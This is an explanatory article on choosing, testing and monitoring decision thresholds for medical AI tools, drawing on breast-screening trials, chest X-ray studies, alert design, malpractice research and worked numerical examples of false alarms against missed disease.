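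These figures also show a weakness in effective sensitivity, which depends on what counts as acting on the advice. The response rate is 77% if partly following the advice counts, and 20% if it doesn't. Before comparing two thresholds, a hospital has to decide which response would help the patient.

### Graded alerts

Graded alerts are an attempt to avoid choosing between settings A and B. The AI interrupts clinicians only for the highest scores and shows a quieter signal for middle scores. PSNet recommends this approach. Graded alerts may also appeal to manufacturers, who have been reluctant to remove alerts because they fear liability if a patient is then harmed.

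In the sepsis example, the hospital could use B's threshold for red alerts and show yellow alerts for patients who score between the two thresholds. It would get 15 true and 49 false red alerts, and 3 true and 147 false yellow ones. Only 2% of the yellow alerts would be correct, which equals the prevalence, so a patient with a yellow alert would be no more likely to have sepsis than one picked at random. That patient would still be about eight times as likely to have sepsis as one with no alert.

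If clinicians acted on 90% of the true red alerts and 20% of the true yellow ones, they would treat 14.1 cases, compared with 13.5 at setting B alone. That gain would disappear if the yellow alerts led them to act on only 86% of the true red ones.

Penda's yellow tier is much more informative. Reviewers found diagnostic errors in 35% of the visits that ended in yellow for diagnosis, and treatment errors in 54% of those that ended in yellow for treatment. The first version of Penda's system had only the red pop-ups, and testing showed that they left out many less serious problems that clinicians could have corrected. The green tick was useful too, because without it clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Korom and colleagues did not compare the three colours with a single type of alert, so the study can't show how much the grading contributed.

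Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a two-level alert in one session and a three-level alert, with a middle category for close calls, in another. The third level did not make them better at detecting conflicts in either experiment, and in the first it made their tracking about 7% worse. An earlier experiment they cite had found a benefit when the operator's other task was difficult. Judging how urgent a middle-tier alert is takes attention, which seems most likely to be worthwhile where problems are as common as they were in Penda's clinics.

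## Missed diagnoses and the case for higher sensitivity

A missed disease usually does more harm than a false alarm, which favors a sensitive AI. A physician who reviews the AI's flags can dismiss the false ones but can't catch a disease in a case the AI never flagged. The AI should therefore flag doubtful cases too and let the physician decide which flags are correct.

The point about lost cases applies fully only when the physician reviews just the cases the AI flags. A physician who reviews every case can still find some of what the AI missed.

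The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that physicians will act on the extra true flags. Suppose a lower threshold makes the AI flag five more women with cancer and 200 more healthy women per 10,000. If radiologists recall 90% of the extra women with cancer and 10% of the extra healthy women, they find 4.5 more cancers and recall 20 more healthy women, or about four per cancer. If they recall 25% of each group, they find 1.25 more cancers and recall 50 more healthy women, or 40 per cancer, which is the same ratio as if they recalled every extra woman the AI flagged.

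A physician's average accuracy doesn't show how well they will judge the extra cases flagged at a lower threshold, because those cases are usually harder than average. Testing this requires following patients long enough to find the cancers that physicians dismissed, which is possible in breast screening.

### Interval cancers

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. They are typically more aggressive than other cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and their frequency is a central measure of how well a screening programme works. British programmes invite women only every three years, so they have more interval cancers than programmes with shorter gaps.

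Only some interval cancers are reading errors. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. That range may overstate the share of reading errors, since a radiologist who knows where a cancer later appeared will find its early signs more easily.

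In the studies that Lång and colleagues cite, one commercial AI flagged about 45% of interval cancers in advance, giving them scores in roughly the top tenth of its scale. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a newer version did no better on these cancers, which radiologists had missed, although it gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers they found at screening, up from 87.1%.

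*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography AI on the past mammograms of 115,973 British women. The AI flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers and marked the exact spot in 58% of those cases. In a simulation where the AI replaced one of the two human readers, the number of cancers flagged rose by 17.7%. But the simulation did not include arbitration, the further human decision on disputed or proposed recalls.

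### Arbitration of the AI's flags

A companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, added that last stage. It used mammograms from 50,000 women at two London screening centres, of whom 45,602 remained after exclusions, mostly of cases the AI couldn't process. The researchers compared the two original readers' decisions with a workflow in which the AI replaced the second reader. Working in pairs, 22 readers then arbitrated the 8,732 cases that needed it across both workflows. They could see the AI's marks and the human readers' opinions, and their decisions had no effect on the women's care.

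Follow-up lasted 39 months, so it included cancers found at the next screening round as well as interval cancers. In the table, "before" counts a woman as recalled if either reader wanted to recall her.

| | Two human readers, before | Two human readers, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 352 cancers found at the original screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
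| Sensitivity, 136 interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, 235 next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Sensitivity, all 723 cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Before arbitration, the workflow with the AI flagged 473 cancers, 17% more than the 403 flagged by the two human readers. After arbitration, the totals fell to 356 and 347. The remaining gain of 1.2 percentage points in sensitivity could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). The AI met the study's goal of performing no more than five points worse than a human second reader, but it did not lead to earlier detection.

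The arbitrators removed most of the false alarms, but they were no better than chance at telling the later cancers from the other flags. This is clearest at the centre that arbitrates every proposed recall, where they upheld about 24% of the flags on women with interval or next-round cancers and about 25% of the flags on healthy women. That is the unfavourable case in the example above, where review gives no reason to make the AI more sensitive. The arbitrators upheld more than nine in ten flags on cancers found at the original screening, but a more sensitive AI adds few of those.

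### Why readers overruled correct flags

The arbitrators overruled the AI's flags on 93 women with cancer, 80 of whom had interval or next-round cancers. They often had good reason. Experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women. The AI had marked only the wrong place in 36 of these women, both the cancer and something harmless in 20, and only the cancer in 24. The other four each had more than one cancer, of which the AI had found one. Because the AI also flagged 7% of healthy women, some of its flags on women with cancer were bound to be coincidences.

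Readers also overruled the AI more often when earlier mammograms were available. These were available for 75% of the overruled cases, compared with 51% of all cases arbitrated in the AI workflow. The AI doesn't use earlier images, while a reader who can compare them is less concerned by a suspicious area that has looked the same for three years. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers called the AI unreliable when earlier images existed, and 12 said it flagged too many calcifications. The AI also gave no confidence level for its marks.

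The arbitrators dismissed 2,307 of the AI's false flags and 93 of its correct ones, or about 25 false flags for each correct one. If they had upheld every AI flag, they would have found those 93 cancers earlier but also recalled the 2,307 healthy women. A screening programme would accept that exchange if it considered a missed cancer 50 times as bad as a needless recall, but not if it considered it only nine times as bad.

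The AI halved the number of initial human readings, or reduced it by 46% after allowing for the cases it couldn't process, which still need two readers. Arbitrations rose by 22% at the centre that arbitrates every proposed recall and by 142% at the one that arbitrates only disagreements. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, total reading time still fell by 44% at the first centre and 36% at the second. The researchers suggest that a more specific threshold could reduce the number of arbitrations. Their results give some reason to expect that it would miss few additional cancers, since most of the extra cancers flagged were dismissed at arbitration anyway, but they didn't test another threshold.

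### Choosing what to match in Stockholm

Radiologists in Stockholm also seem to have been wary of AI flags in routine screening. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and every case that either radiologist or the AI flagged went to a consensus discussion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that, after discussion, radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged and 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Yet among the women recalled, 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist had cancer, compared with 22% of those flagged by the AI.

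For every 1,000 women flagged by the AI alone, radiologists recalled 46 after discussion and found about ten cancers. For every 1,000 flagged by a single radiologist, they recalled 142 and found about five. The radiologists apparently required stronger evidence to act on the AI's flags, and they might have found more cancers if they had required less. The figures can't show how many more, because the women who were not recalled may have had much less suspicious images. When the article was written, the researchers still planned to check for interval cancers among those women.

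An earlier Stockholm study shows how much work a sensitive setting can send to such discussions. In *Implications for downstream workload based on calibrating an artificial intelligence detection algorithm*, Dembrower, Salim and colleagues (2023) considered two ways to set an AI that replaces the second radiologist. One matches the AI's sensitivity to that of a single radiologist, and the other matches the combined sensitivity of the AI and the first radiologist to that of two radiologists. The study used 1,684 examinations of women with cancer and 5,024 of healthy women, weighted to reflect a realistic prevalence.

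| Who reads | Sensitivity | Women flagged per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 69.7% | 440 |
| Second radiologist | 75.6% | 460 |
| Both radiologists | 78.6% | 610 |
| First radiologist and AI, AI matched to one radiologist | 82.4% | 1,260 |
| First radiologist and AI, pair matched to two radiologists | 78.6% | 700 |

When an AI replaces one of two radiologists, matching it to a single radiologist doubles the number of women flagged. At this stage, a flag from either reader is enough to send a case on. The two radiologists largely flag the same women, so the second adds only 170 to the first one's 440, but the AI tends to raise its false alarms on different women. Matching the AI and radiologist as a pair to the two radiologists increases the number flagged by only 15%.

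The more sensitive setting raises sensitivity by 3.8 percentage points. If 70 of every 10,000 women have cancer, it flags between two and three more cancers per 10,000 women and sends 560 more women to discussion, or about 210 for each additional cancer. Even that ratio assumes that radiologists recall every additional woman with cancer after discussion, and the decisions of the British arbitrators and the ScreenTrustCAD radiologists give little reason to expect that.

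### Higher sensitivity in the MASAI trial

The best evidence that an AI can help radiologists find more cancer without more false alarms comes from Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, an AI that scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false positive.

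*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it (82 and 93 cancers). That difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper end is still below the 20% increase that the researchers had set as the limit for calling the AI no worse than double reading.

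A safety analysis by Lång and colleagues, covering the first 80,033 women, shows how the score concentrated the radiologists' effort.

| AI score | Women | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |
| Top 1% (included in 10) | 490 | 2 | 136 | 277.6 |

More than half of the cancers that screening found in the AI group were among the 490 women with the highest scores. Even so, the radiologists used their discretion and recalled only 189 of these women, 136 of whom had cancer.

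At this stage, the AI group had 44 more recalls and 41 more detected cancers than the standard-reading group. Finding those cancers by lowering the threshold on a single ROC curve would have caused many more false alarms. MASAI avoided them because the AI score gave the radiologists new information. Lång and colleagues designed the trial expecting radiologists to raise fewer false alarms about women with low scores and miss fewer cancers in women with high scores, much like the ideal physician with two cutoffs. Giving most women one reader instead of two also removed a chance for a false alarm and helped cut total readings by 44%.

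Studies without randomisation have found results in the same direction. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that with AI-assisted reading in Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women while the false positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Other changes in the programme could explain part of the improvement.

MASAI is weaker evidence for choosing a sensitive threshold. The cutoff between 9 and 10 decided how many radiologists read an examination, not whether the woman was recalled, and a human read every mammogram. The trial tested one cutoff as part of a package that also included the scores, the marks and the instruction about the top 1%, so it doesn't show what a cutoff of 8 would have done or which part of the package led to the extra cancer detections. The trial also took place at a single reading centre, where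 most of the radiologists were experienced.

The GEMINI study's results suggest that the workflow and the threshold have to be chosen together. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, three combinations of workflow and AI setting raised detection by 8.5–9.4% and lowered recalls by 2.9–5.6%. Others raised detection by a similar 6.6–10.4% but also raised recalls by 2.7–12.0%.

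### Overdiagnosis

Finding more disease helps patients only if the disease would have harmed them. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. If a biopsy confirms an overdiagnosed cancer, it counts as a true positive and adds to the AI's measured sensitivity, but the patient still has surgery, radiotherapy or years of worry without any benefit.

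In breast screening, the concern is greatest for low-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. MASAI's safety analysis reported 60 in situ cancers in the AI group and 38 in the control group, along with 184 and 165 invasive cancers, respectively. In situ cancers made up 22 of the 41 extra cancers in the AI group. Lång and colleagues note that an older generation of detection software found 34% more in situ cancers but no more invasive ones, though that increase could have been due to chance.

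The full trial is more reassuring. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, says that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which it describes as a sign of real benefit. But some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to cause harm, so their type alone can't show whether detecting them helped patients. Kelly and colleagues found that 93% of the cancers flagged only when the AI replaced a human reader were "high risk", but the same caution applies because their definition includes every invasive cancer.

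The value of the extra detection in this trial may depend on how much of it was overdiagnosis. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with the AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. It therefore had about 65 more known cancers after two years, although randomisation should have given both groups nearly the same number at the start. Some of the 65 would probably have been found at a later screening without the AI, and finding them early may have helped. Others may have been overdiagnosed, and chance may account for a few.

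MASAI calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers. In the worst case, where all 65 cancers were harmless, leaving them out would lower the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5% to about 77% and shrink its advantage over standard reading from 6.7 percentage points to about three. Later screening rounds can narrow this range, because if the AI only brought diagnoses forward, fewer cancers should turn up in those rounds among the women screened with AI.

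Because of overdiagnosis, missed cancers are not all equally harmful, and this affects the choice of threshold. The harm of a miss relative to a false alarm is usually estimated for a typical cancer, but the extra cancers found at a lower threshold may be less dangerous or, like some interval cancers, more dangerous. A hospital that counts every extra detection as a typical cancer could set its AI too sensitive.

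### Follow-up tests and other patients

False positives that the reviewing physician does not reject lead to more imaging and sometimes to a biopsy. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which 64.5% of biopsies found cancer when radiologists used AI, compared with 59.2% when they did not. Even with AI, more than a third of biopsies found no cancer.

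Without a physician to remove false positives, these costs grow quickly. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* estimates that an AI reading alone would miss 85 cancers, compared with 144 for double reading. It would also produce 4,097 false positives, substantially more than double reading, and cost an extra 1.35 million Singapore dollars. In the model, the AI still produces greater health gains, at about 18,700 Singapore dollars per additional year of life in full health, but the authors question whether follow-up services could cope.

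When a clinic has too few appointments, a more sensitive setting can delay diagnosis for people who are ill. Suppose a screening programme recalls 400 women a month, 60 of whom have cancer, and its clinic can see 400. A more sensitive AI raises the number of recalls to 600 and the number of cancers among them to 64. If the clinic sees women in no particular order, it will see only about 43 of those with cancer that month, and the other 21 will wait. The new setting finds four more cancers, but the clinic sees about 17 fewer women with cancer that month than it did before. If the extra recalls continue, the queue will lengthen every month.

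Seeing the women with the highest scores first would prevent most of this harm, since scores like those in MASAI put many of the cancers near the front of the queue. It would not help patients outside the programme who need the same radiologists. According to the British study, the country has a 30% shortfall of clinical radiologists, and the readers who arbitrate extra flags are often the ones who would otherwise examine women with symptoms.

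### Liability for dismissed flags

The case for sensitive settings also depends on physicians feeling free to dismiss flags. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep a permanent record of the AI's findings on the stored images, where a patient's lawyer could later find a correct flag that the radiologist rejected. It cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which just over half named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Most claims against radiologists in Britain already allege a missed or late diagnosis of a tumour, according to a review cited in *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*.

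Few such cases reach a public verdict, so researchers have used mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. For the brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it.

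Telling the jurors about the AI's error rates made them more lenient toward the radiologist. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, the share of jurors who sided with the patient fell from half to a third once they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

The same research group then tested whether the radiologist's workflow mattered. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who rejected an AI's correct flag for a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The experiment can't separate the effect of a second look from that of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result.

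Physicians may judge each other similarly, which matters in countries where courts rely on medical experts instead of juries. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to rate a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose after it had harmed a patient. All three groups considered the doctor less reasonable for rejecting an AI's advice to give the standard dose than for accepting it. Americans rated the same nonstandard dose 5.16 out of 7 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when the AI had advised against it. The study covered treatment decisions, so it is only indirect evidence about flags on images.

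Jurors in the radiology experiments were not asked about a healthy patient harmed by tests that followed a false flag. But if physicians expect more blame for dismissing a true flag than for accepting a false one, they will accept more flags, both true and false. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the mock-juror research, makes this point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* and adds that the follow-up tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort.

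In the example at the start, radiologists recalled 10% of the 200 extra healthy women whom the AI flagged. If fear of a lawsuit raised that share to 30%, needless recalls would rise from 20 to 60, while extra cancers found could rise from 4.5 to at most 5. A sensitive setting might make any single dismissal easier to defend, because the hospital could show that most flags are false. But the radiologist would also have many more flags to dismiss, any of which could be a real cancer.

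## How a hospital can set, test and revise the threshold

The arguments about alarm fatigue and missed disease both depend on how common the disease is, how many flags the staff can review, and what physicians do with those flags. These factors differ from one hospital to the next, and a hospital can measure most of them before the AI affects any patient.

### Decisions that come before the threshold

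The hospital has to start by naming the action a flag triggers. A flag might move a scan up the queue, bring in a second reader or start antibiotics, and a threshold that suits one action can be badly wrong for another. The hospital should also record who reads the flagged cases and who, if anyone, reads the rest, because that determines whether anybody can catch the cases the AI misses.

*Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* describes a survey in rural South Africa that had trouble with its threshold. The researchers wanted sputum samples from everyone with abnormal lungs, but they used an AI score cutoff of 60, which they had chosen from earlier studies to find more than 80% of active tuberculosis. In a pilot with 1,090 people, the AI flagged only 54 of the 198 X-rays that the radiologist called abnormal, though the cutoff may have been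 adequate for active tuberculosis. Staff had to track down 131 people who had already gone home, and they never reached 22 of them.

Next, patients, the physicians who review flags and the clinicians who receive referrals can agree on how many false positives they would accept to avoid one miss. A false positive here is a healthy person whom both the AI and the physician call positive. A flag that the physician dismisses takes only reading time, which the hospital should count separately. The group may not need to agree on one number, since a range is often enough to choose a setting.

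The hospital then limits the number of flags per shift, based on how long a careful review takes. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in Manila that set its threshold from referral targets, the number of cases found and practical limits, then adjusted it after monitoring and feedback. The programme screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases of tuberculosis. A referral target keeps the workload manageable but doesn't show how many cases fall below the threshold, so the hospital also needs to estimate sensitivity.

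### Estimating local operating points

Sensitivity is hard to measure when the disease is rare. If it is about 85%, the hospital needs roughly 200 patients with the disease to estimate it to within five percentage points. At 2% prevalence, that means 10,000 scans with known outcomes. The share of cases that the AI flags is much easier to measure, because the hospital doesn't need to know which patients are ill.

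Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*. They estimated sensitivity at each threshold on 563 X-rays, many from ill patients, then applied the same thresholds to 15,786 routine X-rays from a Munich hospital and counted how many the AI flagged. As a check, a radiologist also read 400 of the routine X-rays. The table shows the results for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with sensitivity and specificity taken from those 400 X-rays.

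| Patients and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatients, 0.145 (manufacturer's default) | 46.8% | 98.0% | 10.6% |
| Outpatients, 0.033 | 63.8% | 88.2% | 22.5% |
| Outpatients, 0.009 | 87.2% | 69.3% | 44.0% |
| Inpatients, 0.145 (manufacturer's default) | 76.3% | 88.8% | 40.6% |
| Inpatients, 0.033 | 93.5% | 66.4% | 59.1% |

At the default threshold, the AI missed more than half of the effusions in outpatients but only a quarter of those in inpatients, so one threshold for the whole hospital would be a poor choice. For lung nodules in inpatients, the default was too low. Raising it increased specificity from 68% to 82% with no loss of sensitivity, although the sample contained only 11 nodules.

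A table or graph like this is more useful than the rule that Rudolph and colleagues use to pick a threshold from it. They stop lowering the threshold when one more percentage point of sensitivity would add more than one percentage point to the share of X-rays flagged. That share is prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate, so it rises by as much as sensitivity only where the false positive rate does too. The rule therefore picks the threshold with the highest Youden index among the hospital's own patients, and it has the same hidden weighting as that index. At the outpatient prevalences in the study, it treats a missed effusion as about three times as bad as a false positive and a missed pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as 39 times as bad, only because pneumothorax is rarer.

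*How threshold customisation affects the performance of a multiclass X-ray AI model* (Sim, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a commercial AI on 816 chest X-rays in Singapore. Lowering the AI's threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised sensitivity from 87.3% to 93.2% and reduced specificity from about 85% to 71.7%. The 85% figure is inferred from the published predictive values, which also imply that half of the X-rays were abnormal. At that proportion, the change added just over two false positives for each extra abnormal X-ray found. If only 10% of X-rays were abnormal, it would add about 20.

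A polyclinic then used the 0.10 threshold. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage Program* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI flagged 69.8% of 587 X-rays. At the error rates from the earlier study, it would have flagged 61% if half of the X-rays were abnormal, and 41% if a fifth were. Either the clinic's patients were unusually ill or specificity was lower than expected. Flagged X-rays were moved forward for a radiologist to read the same day, but flagging 70% of them does little to prioritize the urgent ones. Doctors told the researchers that the AI tended to overcall, and some preferred to wait for the radiologist. A radiologist still read every X-ray, usually by the next day, so the clinic could call back patients whose disease the AI had missed.

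### Running the AI silently

In a silent test, the AI runs on new patients where the hospital plans to use it, but nobody treating them sees its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines this as prospective testing that does not affect care. If the hospital stores every score, it can compare all its candidate thresholds from a single run. It can also measure how many flags the AI raises on the busiest shifts and how often it rejects an image.

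*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long silent test, at five British hospital sites, of an AI meant to pick out normal chest X-rays that could wait. The AI had 97% sensitivity and 35% specificity. It called 80% of the 63,083 X-rays abnormal, so the sites learned, without delaying anyone's care, that only a fifth could have moved down the queue.

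Another British project, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, used a silent run to choose configuration settings and prepare its safety documents. Practice varies widely, and Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that clear guidelines are lacking. A hospital should at least fix the model version before it starts and write down what result would make it stop.

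A silent test, in which physicians don't see the AI's output, can't show how they will respond to it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends following it with studies of overrides and automation bias. To measure the combined error rates of physician and AI at each candidate threshold, the physicians who will use the AI should read past cases with known outcomes at each setting, including cases the AI missed.

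### An example with a daily limit

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI checks 1,000 CT scans a day for a disease that 20 of the patients have. Physicians ordered the scans for other reasons. Radiologists review the scans the AI flags, and nobody checks the rest for the disease. The radiologists have five hours a day for this work and need three minutes per scan, so they can review 100 daily. The hospital counts each false positive that a radiologist wrongly confirms as one unit of harm, each miss as 30 and each review as 0.1.

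| Per day | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True flags | 19 | 17 | 14 |
| False flags | 151 | 73 | 26 |
| Reviews required | 170 | 90 | 40 |
| True flags that radiologists confirm | 17 | 16 | 13 |
| False flags that radiologists confirm | 20 | 11 | 4 |
| Ill patients missed by the AI or the radiologist | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Total harm | 127 | 140 | 218 |

Setting A does the least harm but requires 170 reviews, so the hospital should choose B. If it chose A and reviewed only the first 100 flags to arrive, the radiologists would find about 10 cases a day, fewer than at setting C. Reviewing the highest scores first would avoid most of that loss, but it amounts to raising the threshold.

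B is better than C whenever a miss is more than four times as bad as a false positive, so people who put that ratio at 10 and at 50 can agree on B over C. A is better than B only when the ratio is above 17. A hospital that puts the ratio at 30 therefore has a reason to find four more hours of radiologists' time a day, which would let it use A and detect one more case.

The 90 reviews at setting B are an average. If flags arrive at random, there will be more than 100 on about one day in seven, and the hospital needs a plan for the overflow.

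### Who controls the threshold

Some hospitals can't follow this procedure because the manufacturer controls the threshold. Cushnan, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool*, tested a mammography AI on images from 26,000 British women, plus a separate set of women with cancer. The vendor declined to provide continuous scores and supplied only yes-or-no answers at two settings, one that matched the specificity of human second readers and one that it recommended for clinical use. The recommended setting had higher sensitivity and lower specificity, although the study's radiologists thought the screening programme couldn't manage more recalls. Without the scores, a hospital can't test any other setting.

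*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial AIs at their default thresholds because scores and adjustable thresholds were not available for both. Only 4% of one tool's pneumothorax flags were correct, compared with 38% of the other's. These figures are rough, since only 20 pneumothoraces were visible on the X-rays, but a hospital with the first tool would want to try a higher threshold. A hospital should therefore ask for scores, an adjustable threshold and notice of updates before it signs a contract. If the threshold is fixed, the hospital can still change what a flag triggers or which patients the AI examines.

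Letting each physician adjust the threshold is unlikely to work well. Meyer and Sheridan (2017), in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, analysed when users can set an alert correctly and concluded that they often can't. Users react strongly to false positives and have trouble collecting the information they need. In the example above, moving from A to B spares a radiologist responsible for 50 of the 1,000 scans about four false flags every day. It also leaves one more ill patient unflagged every ten days, and the radiologist may never hear of that patient. Complaints about false flags are useful evidence, but a group that also sees data on misses should make the decision.

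### Finding the misses

An override log shows which flags physicians rejected, and checking those cases shows how many of the rejected flags were false. If physicians review only flagged cases, the log can't include the AI's misses, and a hospital that calculated the AI's sensitivity from the reviewed cases alone would always get 100%. If physicians review every case, they catch some of the AI's misses, but the log still leaves out the ones they also missed.

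Somebody therefore has to read a random sample of unflagged cases, preferably mixed with flagged ones so that the reader doesn't know which are which. If a share m of unflagged cases are misses, the chance that n of them contain no miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that has to fall to 5%, which gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − m) ≈ 3/m

| | Misses among unflagged cases | Cases to read |
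|---|---|---|
| 1% prevalence, 90% sensitivity and specificity | 10 of 8,920 (0.11%) | about 2,700 |
| The same, with sensitivity down to 80% | 20 of 8,930 (0.22%) | about 1,340 |
| The British silent test | 31 of 12,422 (0.25%) | about 1,200 |

The last row uses the 31 clinically significant misses that Storey and colleagues found. Their reported miss rate of 0.05% is a share of all 63,083 X-rays. The rate among the X-rays that the AI called normal was five times as high, and this is the relevant rate for sampling.

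A single miss doesn't show that the AI's sensitivity has fallen. To detect a fall from 90% to 80% at 1% prevalence, the hospital would have to read about 8,000 unflagged cases, where it would expect 18 misses instead of nine. If it raised an alarm at 15 or more misses, it would detect the fall nearly 80% of the time and raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. These figures hold only if the reader finds every miss. One who finds 70% of them would have to read about 43% more cases.

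Sampling more heavily just below the threshold reduces the reading needed to find missed cases. In the MASAI breast screening trial, 30 of the 36 cancers found below the top score were in examinations that scored 8 or 9, which made up 17% of examinations. Reading those would find cancers almost five times as fast as sampling evenly. The hospital must still read some low-scoring cases and weight the results, or it will overestimate the miss rate. It can also find misses through later diagnoses in hospital records and cancer registries, which require no extra reading but can take years to arrive.

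It is unclear how many hospitals do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models.

### When to check again

A change in prevalence alters the best threshold, but the change may be hard to detect from the number of flags. If prevalence in the example fell from 2% to 1%, the number of flags at setting B would fall only from 90 to about 82 a day, but the share that were correct would fall from 19% to 10%.

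If the AI's probabilities were calibrated and only prevalence has changed, the hospital can correct them by multiplying the predicted odds of disease by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. Suppose a model calibrated at 20% prevalence moves to a clinic where prevalence is 5%. The multiplier is (5/95)/(20/80), or 0.21, so a predicted risk of 10% becomes about 2%. To flag people whose true risk is at least 10%, the clinic would set the threshold at a predicted risk of about 35%. The correction fails if the clinic's patients also have milder disease, so the hospital needs to check it against local outcomes.

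New equipment can change a tool's error rates. Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues tested two tools for detecting pleural effusions. The first found 72.3% of effusions on standard X-rays but only 44.7% on portable ones, while the second found 85.6% and 82.6%. A hospital that bought more portable machines could therefore lose a lot of sensitivity with the first tool and little with the second. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement from five radiology societies, advises testing accuracy on the local population before use and monitoring it for drift afterwards.

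A hospital can fix some failures by moving the threshold. PYCAD's *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires* describes a 2026 preprint about a childhood pneumonia model trained on X-rays from Guangzhou, where its threshold gave 95% sensitivity. On X-rays from Bangladesh and Vietnam, the model still ranked the children usefully by likelihood of pneumonia, but its scores almost never reached that threshold. A lower threshold could restore much of the sensitivity, though no threshold would help if the ranking had failed too.

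After a model update, as after a move to a new country, a score of 0.10 may not mean what it did before. The hospital should run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and choose the threshold again. When staff change, the hospital should retest the physicians rather than the AI, because new residents may accept false flags that specialists would reject. Even the same radiologists can change how often they agree with an AI over the years.

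### Language models without a score

A hospital can create several operating points even if a language model answers only in words. It can ask for graded answers, like the colours used in Penda Health's clinics, and decide which grades trigger an action. It can also ask the model the same question five times and flag the case if the number of positive answers reaches a chosen minimum, from one to five. This gives up to five thresholds, though fewer useful ones if the model nearly always gives the same answer. If the model states a probability, the hospital has to check its calibration against outcomes.

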